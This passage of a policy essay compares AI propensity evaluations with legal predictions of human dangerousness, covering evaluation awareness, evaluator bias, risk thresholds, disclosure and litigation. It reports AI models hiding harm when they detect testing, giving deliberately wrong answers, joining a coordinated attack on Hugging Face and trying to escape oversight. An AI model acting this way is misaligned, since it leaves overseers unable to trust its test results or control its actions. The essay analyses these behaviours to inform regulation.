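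Assessments of AI models can also become outdated as the models change. Tools that predict human behavior have the same weakness, and *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) notes that they adapt badly when the people they assess differ from those in the original data. But human populations usually change over years or decades, while Williams and colleagues' study covered four OpenAI releases between August 2025 and March 2026. By the time researchers finished a follow-up as long as the Baxstrom one, few people would still be using the model they had tested.

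Results from an older model can be badly wrong about how a newer one will behave. When Anthropic reran the situations behind its four incidents, its newer models acted harmfully in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Claude Mythos 5. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* studied models that answer harmful requests with replies that sound dangerous but are deliberately wrong. This behavior varied unpredictably even within the same model family, and the researchers found no apparent cause.

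The previous version of a model is still a decent guide to common misbehavior in the next. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each kind of misbehavior would stay as common as before was about as accurate overall as OpenAI's simulation. Williams and colleagues also found that the typical rate varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, perhaps because users and system prompts change too. But the previous version might be no guide at all to a dangerous tendency that appears suddenly.

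### One mistake, many copies

Suppose a parole board releases 1,000 people, each with a 5% risk of violence. The board can plan for about 50 of them to be violent, because the number will nearly always be between 36 and 64 as long as one person's behavior doesn't affect another's.

Now suppose that 1,000 companies install the same model, and that there is a 5% chance it has a hidden flaw that will cause serious harm wherever it runs. The average number of companies harmed is again 50, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000. A regulator who looked only at the average would miss the main difference between the two cases.

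Real models fall somewhere in between, because copies of the same model don't always do the same thing. One of OpenAI's internal research models mainly carried out the July attack on Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part, but other agents refused to join because they judged it unethical. Once a developer finds a shared flaw, it may be able to fix every copy at once, whereas a hospital has to treat its patients one at a time.

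### Behaving well for the examiner

A prisoner at a parole hearing knows what the hearing is for. AI models often recognize when they are being tested too, and GPT-5.2 did so nearly every time in conventional tests. This awareness makes both prisoners and models harder to predict, but researchers can address the problem only in models.

In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. Ordinary tests may therefore make some models look safer than they are. The size of the effect is uncertain because the intervention could also disturb other things in the model. Still, it gives AI researchers at least a way to estimate how much awareness of being tested changes behavior, whereas nobody can remove a prisoner's awareness of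 the parole board.

### Developers as their own experts

In the 2013 experiment on forensic experts, a 15-minute talk with a lawyer shifted some experts' scores toward the side they thought had hired them. An AI developer's evaluators are usually its own employees, and they often design the test, run it and write the report. A bad result could delay a product that their colleagues have spent months on.

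Rane (2026) argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that an AI system's creators are the people best able to foresee its harmful behavior but currently have the least incentive to look for it. *The case for evaluating model behaviors* adds that tendencies such as power-seeking affect a developer's profits only very indirectly. Its author thinks other people could probably build much more thorough tests of these tendencies than developers would by default. According to *Deviant Machines*, the organization that operates an agent controls the record of an incident and decides how to label it and when to disclose it.

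Anthropic's account of its own incidents shows how much the label can change even when what the models did is not in dispute. In July 2026, when it had found only three of the four incidents, the company said they looked more like a failure in how people had set up and run the tests than a failure of the models' alignment. One reason it gave was that the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased toward that belief. The first explanation put less blame on the models, as we would expect if allegiance had influenced it. It could also have been an honest first attempt, and Anthropic published the correction itself.

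Nobody seems to have repeated the 2013 experiment with AI evaluators, though it would be fairly easy. Researchers could give 100 evaluators the same records of a model's behavior, tell half of them they were working for the developer and the other half they were working for a regulator, and compare the ratings.

Predictions about AI models are in one respect harder to contest than predictions made at a trial. A defendant can hire an expert to review the same file the prosecution's expert used, but Williams and colleagues say that the best evidence of how a model will behave comes from private user conversations, which only developers have. However, they checked their predictions against what happened, which Richard Coons never did, and they published their worst miss. A developer that makes checkable forecasts and reports its misses deserves more trust than an independent expert who does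 neither.

### What people and models have in common

A rate of misbehavior always depends partly on the setting. Texas prisoners whom juries had called dangerous committed little serious violence behind locked doors and under guard, but that doesn't show what they would have done outside prison. OpenAI reported that the sort of behavior behind the Hugging Face attack fell a hundredfold when its models ran inside the normal product setup. Anthropic warns that failure rates from its staged scenarios are only rough, because its researchers were searching for failures and often tailored the details to particular models. A failure is more worrying if a similar situation could arise in real use.

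When a court confines a person, or a developer holds back a model after a bad test result, nobody learns whether the prediction was right. Williams and colleagues could check their forecasts only because OpenAI released the models. Developers can partly avoid this problem, known as selective labels, by testing an unrestricted copy, as AISI did when it turned off the safety filters. But AISI cautioned that its test conditions didn't reflect how the public can use these models.

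Courts and AI researchers also treat words as signs of how a person or model will act. Texas prosecutors did this with James Broadnax's rap lyrics, and researchers do it with a model's answers to questionnaires. The July attack shows how unreliable this can be. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the activity was outside their task but joined in anyway, while others wrote that it was unethical and stayed out, so the objections alone did not show which agents would take part.

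A model's written reasoning has one advantage over a defendant's explanation in that it exists before the act. Criminologists have long wondered whether offenders talk themselves into a crime or make up excuses afterward, but they can't easily find out because they can only ask after the crime. With models, researchers can count how often a written excuse comes before the act and test whether it predicts what the model does next.

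### Are models products instead of people?

An engineer might object that AI models should be compared to products rather than people. Companies design the models, choose what to train them on, sell them and can withdraw them. Engineers test a car's safety by crashing it into a wall, and if somebody gets hurt later, a court decides whether the manufacturer is responsible. Neither step involves the kind of character assessment used to judge whether a person is dangerous. Rane describes a case like this, *Benavides v. Tesla*, a wrongful-death suit under Florida's product liability law. Tesla argued that the driver should have paid attention and taken over from its Autopilot system, but the jury was not persuaded.

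For deciding who should have to produce the evidence about an AI model, product testing is a better comparison than predicting human dangerousness. A model has no established right to liberty for a court to weigh against public safety, its maker can pay for testing, and a recall is a normal response to a defect.

But models are engineered less directly than brakes. Engineers can work out a car's stopping distance from the parts they chose. *Declare and Justify* (2024) explains that developers instead shape a frontier model through training, without building in specific abilities. They don't know what it can do until they test it, and sometimes not even then. The paper quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called predicting a new model's abilities "a fun guessing game". If developers have to guess what a model can do, they can hardly infer its tendencies from its design.

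Product tests also need evidence that they predict failures in use. A crash test is valuable only if cars that do well in it protect people better on the road. Researchers can check this because thousands of cars of each type are on the road and many of them crash.

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), in which more than 100 researchers and officials set out priorities for AI safety research, distinguishes two engineering checks. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users and society. A model could pass verification by passing every test its developer wrote, but fail validation because it causes harm in a situation nobody thought to test.

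Products can behave differently during a test. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution only while the tests were running. Engineers installed that software on purpose, but a model can pick up the same ability in training without anyone intending it. Investigators caught Volkswagen after researchers measured the cars' emissions on real roads. Rane asks for similar testing of AI, done independently on a representative sample of the ways people actually use a system.

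Existing product rules don't supply this evidence ready-made. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that risk-management standards predate today's most advanced models, and that emerging safety practices often fit those standards poorly or may even undermine them. Some industries ask manufacturers for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended the idea but said the method was still at an early stage and nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of more dangerous future systems.

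OpenAI has made a good start by comparing forecasts of common misbehavior in chat with real use, but tests for sabotage and other rare, serious failures still seem to lack evidence linking their results to behavior in real use. A regulator who treats these tests as product tests would need the same evidence as a judge who treats them as predictions of dangerousness.

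## How law could use AI propensity assessments

The European Union already asks for some evidence about propensities. Companies that sign its code of practice must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, they must examine a model's capabilities, its propensities and the setting in which people will use it. The evidence comes mostly from the developers' own tests, usually with some outside evaluation. But whether the rules cover a model depends largely on its capabilities. In comments on ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu, people who drafted the safety chapter explain that the AI Act's definition of systemic risk mainly concerns capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes such a risk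 once training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, so a smaller model with alarming tendencies could fall outside these rules.

The United States restricted models in 2026 because of what people might do with them. On June 2, an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking skills but said it created no licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a license, and Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic said officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow way around the models' safety controls, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Within three weeks, the department reviewed "diversion risks", the danger that a technology reaches the wrong people, and lifted the restrictions.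 Propensities would matter more under a proposal that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in November. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei wants mandatory tests for dangers that include loss of control, after which the government could block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk. A model that could escape human control is dangerous mainly if it would try, so those tests would have to measure propensities as well as capabilities.

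### How high does the risk have to be?

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to restrict a model that has a probability *p* of causing serious harm if its developer releases it. Restricting a harmless model causes a loss C1, such as fewer sales and slower medical research. Releasing a harmful one causes a loss C2. For simplicity, assume that correct decisions cause no loss and that a restriction prevents all of the harm.

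A restriction is a mistake only if the model is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C1. The expected cost of a release is *p* × C2. Restricting is therefore the better choice when *p* × C2 is greater than (1 − *p*) × C1, which we can rearrange as

*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If wrongly releasing a model is as harmful as wrongly restricting it, the regulator should restrict the model when the risk is above 50%. If a wrongful release is nine times as harmful, the threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%.

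This explains why a warning that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. In the original example of 1,000 people, the test was right about only 21% of those it flagged. If a model had a 21% risk, the regulator should release it if wrongful release and wrongful restriction are equally bad, but restrict it if wrongful release is nine times as bad.

Standards of proof reflect the same tradeoff between two kinds of mistake. "More likely than not", the usual standard in a lawsuit over money, treats both mistakes as equally bad. The eighteenth-century judge William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. Many lawyers would put proof beyond a reasonable doubt near that figure.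 The "clear and convincing" standard from *Addington* lies in between. If it means 75%, wrongly committing someone counts as three times as bad as wrongly letting them go.

These thresholds are all at least 50% because courts usually consider it worse to take someone's liberty or money by mistake than to fail to take it when they should. Nobody's liberty is at stake when the government restricts a model, so a legislature could reasonably choose a much lower threshold. Lowering the risk that the government must prove would be clearer than lowering the standard of proof. For example, a statute could require clear and convincing evidence that the chance of serious harm is above 10%.

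The rule can lead to the wrong decision if the probability isn't calibrated. With the 10% threshold, C1 is 1 and C2 is 9. If an evaluator reports a 21% risk when the true figure is 2%, the regulator will restrict the model at an expected cost of 0.98, compared with 0.18 for releasing it. If the evaluator instead reports 2% because the model recognized the tests, and the true figure is 21%, the regulator will release it at an expected cost of 1.89, compared with 0.79 for restricting it.

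A high AUC doesn't solve this, because AUC measures how well scores rank cases, and the regulator needs a probability to compare with the threshold. Many propensity scores, such as Romero and colleagues' scores from −3 to +3, aren't probabilities of harm. OpenAI's forecasts of how often ChatGPT would misbehave are much closer to what the regulator needs, but they cover common problems in ordinary chat.

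### A condition of release

The best reason to require a propensity test before release is that the developer still controls every copy of the model at that point. Once the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), it can't recall the copies others have downloaded.

The leading developers disagree about how much power the evaluator should have. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that the government be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares this proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft, and notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal couldn't block a release. It also finds that most of what OpenAI's plan needs doesn't exist yet, including defined thresholds and institutions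 to do the assessments.

Any such rule has to settle who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often will be. No number of passed tests can prove that a model will never cause a disaster, so a developer required to prove this could get stuck, as British prisoners did under imprisonment for public protection. But if the government carried the whole burden of proof, it would have to make its case with evidence that the developer holds.

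A sensible compromise would divide the burden between the developer and the government. The developer would have to run specified tests and give evaluators access, both tasks it can complete. The government would then have to show that the risk is above the threshold.

The June order did nothing like this. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and said other models shared them, but outsiders couldn't check this. According to S&P Global (2026), a senior Commerce official later told Congress that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to. The restriction may still have been justified, but a developer can't respond to the government's reasons without knowing them.

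The main argument against making release depend on these tests is that a good result is weak evidence of safety. Risk tools for people are better at identifying those who are safe than those who are dangerous, but the reverse may be true of tests for AI models. A model that sabotages code in a realistic test has shown that it will do so in at least one setting. A model that behaves well may be safe, but it may also have recognized the test or had a lot of practice at similar ones.

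The most popular benchmarks would not help here. Prandi and colleagues found no questions in them that tested whether a model could evade human oversight or copy itself, so evidence is missing about the ability to escape control as well as the tendency. For now, a bad result on a realistic test seems reason enough to delay a release and investigate, but a good result shouldn't be the main reason to approve one.

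### A trigger for closer monitoring

Weak evidence is easier to accept if the only consequence is closer monitoring. Monitoring costs something whether or not the model is dangerous, and it prevents only part of the harm. If it costs *m* and prevents a share *e* of the harm, it is worthwhile when *p* × *e* × C2 is greater than *m*, so the threshold is

*p* > *m* / (*e* × C2)

Suppose the harm would cost 1,000 times as much as the monitoring, and the monitoring would prevent half of it. Any probability of harm above 0.2% would then justify the cost of monitoring.

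Monitoring also reduces the problem of selective labels, because the model stays in use. The EU's incident-reporting rules could add to this evidence. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer must report within two days if its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. If developers also reported how much people used each model, regulators could start to calculate base rates.

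A threshold as low as 0.2% might make the test pointless. If nobody can show that any advanced model's risk is below it, the law should require monitoring for all of them. Propensity results would still help decide what to look for, since a model that lied to auditors in an evaluation needs different monitoring from one that tried to copy itself.

Monitoring has other drawbacks. It can involve reading people's private conversations. It may also come too late, because an agent that breaks into a computer system can do a lot of damage before a person reads the alert.

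A finding about a model's propensities should expire, so that nobody relies on it for years as New York's hospitals did with findings about the Baxstrom patients. It should expire whenever the developer retrains the model, changes its standing instructions or gives it new tools. It should also expire after a fixed period, because people find new uses for a model that hasn't changed. When a finding expires, evaluators should test the model on new scenarios, since the developer may have trained it on the old ones.

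Stanton reports that Anthropic already has one time-limited restriction, a 14-day wait after training a model before letting it do research to improve future models. A fixed wait is easy to check and stops a temporary precaution from becoming permanent. But two weeks may be too short to find a rare problem, so the wait should end only if testers have finished their work and found nothing that needs more time.

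### A duty to disclose

Requiring developers to publish their test results is less burdensome than blocking a model, and it lets other people check the results for mistakes. The EU code already calls for a description of how a model should behave. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* says this covers the model's principles, how it should prioritize them and which topics it should refuse, where these could significantly affect systemic risk. A developer could publish its test results alongside that description so readers could see where the model falls short of it.

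A test result can mislead on its own, since a model that passes all 1,000 tests could still fail thousands of times in a million uses. A disclosure law should therefore require developers to state their error rates, which *Daubert* lets judges ask about. Developers should also report how many different scenarios they tested, the margin of error, and how their earlier forecasts turned out. A general warning, like the one Wisconsin judges get with COMPAS scores, is a poor substitute for these details.

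Disclosure can also make the most careful companies look worst, so the law would have to require a minimum amount of testing. Amodei's proposal partly does this by requiring a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally.

Another objection is that developers could train their models on any test scenarios that become public. Developers could avoid this by publishing the methods and results but leaving the scenarios with independent evaluators. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the EU code gives such evaluators access to a model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. But a developer can skip outside evaluation if it has already shown the model to be as safe as a comparable one, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after a reasonable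 search. The first exception is risky because a new model can behave quite differently from the one before it.

The US government's own rules are harder to examine. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework for advanced models in August but did not release it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that outsiders still didn't know, among other things, which models the framework covers.

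### Evidence in a lawsuit after harm

After someone has been hurt, a court has to decide what caused the injury and whether the company was careful enough, rather than predict whether the model will cause harm. Results from tests done before release can be very good evidence of whether the company was careful enough. If a model deleted customers' files in testing and the company released it without fixing the problem, the company can hardly argue that the loss was unforeseeable.

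Amodei supports this use of liability. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz agrees but doubts that liability alone is enough, because it doesn't give companies the right incentives.

A test is much weaker evidence of what the model did on a particular occasion. If a model lies in 2% of test conversations, that hardly shows that it lied to the person who is suing. A log of the actual conversation would be far better evidence. American courts generally don't let lawyers use someone's character to prove that they did a particular thing, and similar caution makes sense for AI test results.

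The injured person may not be able to get that log. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) examined how companies resist demands for evidence about AI and other automated systems. They describe a "Catch-22" in which a person must explain why the evidence is necessary before seeing it but can't do so convincingly without seeing it.

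TrueAllele is a program that analyzes DNA for criminal cases. In 21 of 24 proceedings where the two sides disputed access to its source code, courts declined to order disclosure. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California court thought that published descriptions of the method and existing studies gave the defense enough information. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court noted that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies, and granted access.

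The defense in *Pickett* also had the unusual advantage of an audit of a similar DNA program. The audit had found a design choice that could overstate the likelihood of guilt and that nobody could have spotted from the documentation. The auditors could find it only because another court had ordered the release of that program's code.

TrueAllele isn't a chatbot or an agent, and the count includes only disputes that reached a judge. But the same problem would arise with a propensity test that a developer designed, ran and wrote up itself. It could be worse if the injured person sues only a business that bought the model, because the developer is then outside the lawsuit and courts give outsiders more protection from demands for evidence.

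A company may grant its opponents access without giving them a practical way to use it. In its copyright case against OpenAI, *The New York Times* searched the company's training data on two virtual machines that OpenAI had provided. After the newspaper's side had spent more than 150 hours searching, the programs and search results on one machine disappeared, and each side blamed the other. Cen and colleagues therefore say that litigants lack expertise, computing power and software infrastructure, as well as the model, its data, its documentation and its logs.

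They also point out that one kind of access can often replace another. A company that refuses to hand over a model might let an independent expert test it under supervision. This would work especially well for assessing propensities, because an expert who has the logs could rerun the same version of the model in the same situation.

That requires the company to have kept the right version. Developers often update or retire models, so the law should make them preserve each released version, with its standing instructions and tools, for as long as people can sue over it. Keeping logs is more controversial because they contain other people's conversations. In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to retain chats that users had deleted, and OpenAI appealed on privacy grounds.

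The strongest argument against using test results in lawsuits is that developers might run fewer tests if each one could become evidence against them. Mandatory testing would mostly remove that incentive. *Ewert* is a useful precedent because it put the duty to check a tool on the institution that used it.

### Should the law rely on weak measures when harm may be irreversible?

If a disaster can't be undone, C2 may be enormous. Suppose that a wrongful release would do 999 times as much harm as a wrongful restriction, so the threshold is 0.1%. Suppose also that the regulator puts the risk at 0.05% before testing and uses a test as weak as the earlier 70% one. If the test flags the model, the estimated risk rises to about 0.12%. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to about 0.02%. Even a poor test can therefore change the right decision. The regulator should restrict a flagged model because its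 estimated risk is above the threshold, even though the warning is almost certainly a false alarm.

A developer that waits can also change its mind and release the model later, but it can't undo a pandemic that the model helped to cause. Anthropic delayed training its next model by about two months, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its security and alignment work, though no incident had prompted the delay.

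But in this example, the test affects the decision only if the regulator's initial estimate is between about 0.04% and 0.23%. Whatever the test result, the regulator should release the model if the estimate is below that range and restrict it if the estimate is above. Nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe that precisely, because no base rate exists. The regulator's guess would therefore usually determine the decision, and the test would make that guess look more scientific than it is.

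Another problem with the argument is that a large enough C2 would justify blocking every advanced model forever, just as a large enough fear of reoffending would justify never releasing any prisoner. Delay can also do irreversible harm, for example to patients who die before AI helps find a treatment. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause partly because of such benefits and partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

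Weak evidence is also easy to misuse. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that a president with secret power over model releases could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family has invested. If officials can act on a small chance of disaster, a court will struggle to tell whether they sincerely fear it or are using it as an excuse.

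These objections are much weaker against a short delay that ends unless the government produces better evidence than they are against an open-ended ban. The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress may need to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. Amodei also wants a well-defined process that would prevent arbitrary, secret decisions. The time limit may be the most important safeguard, because without one the government has little reason to keep testing a model it has already blocked.
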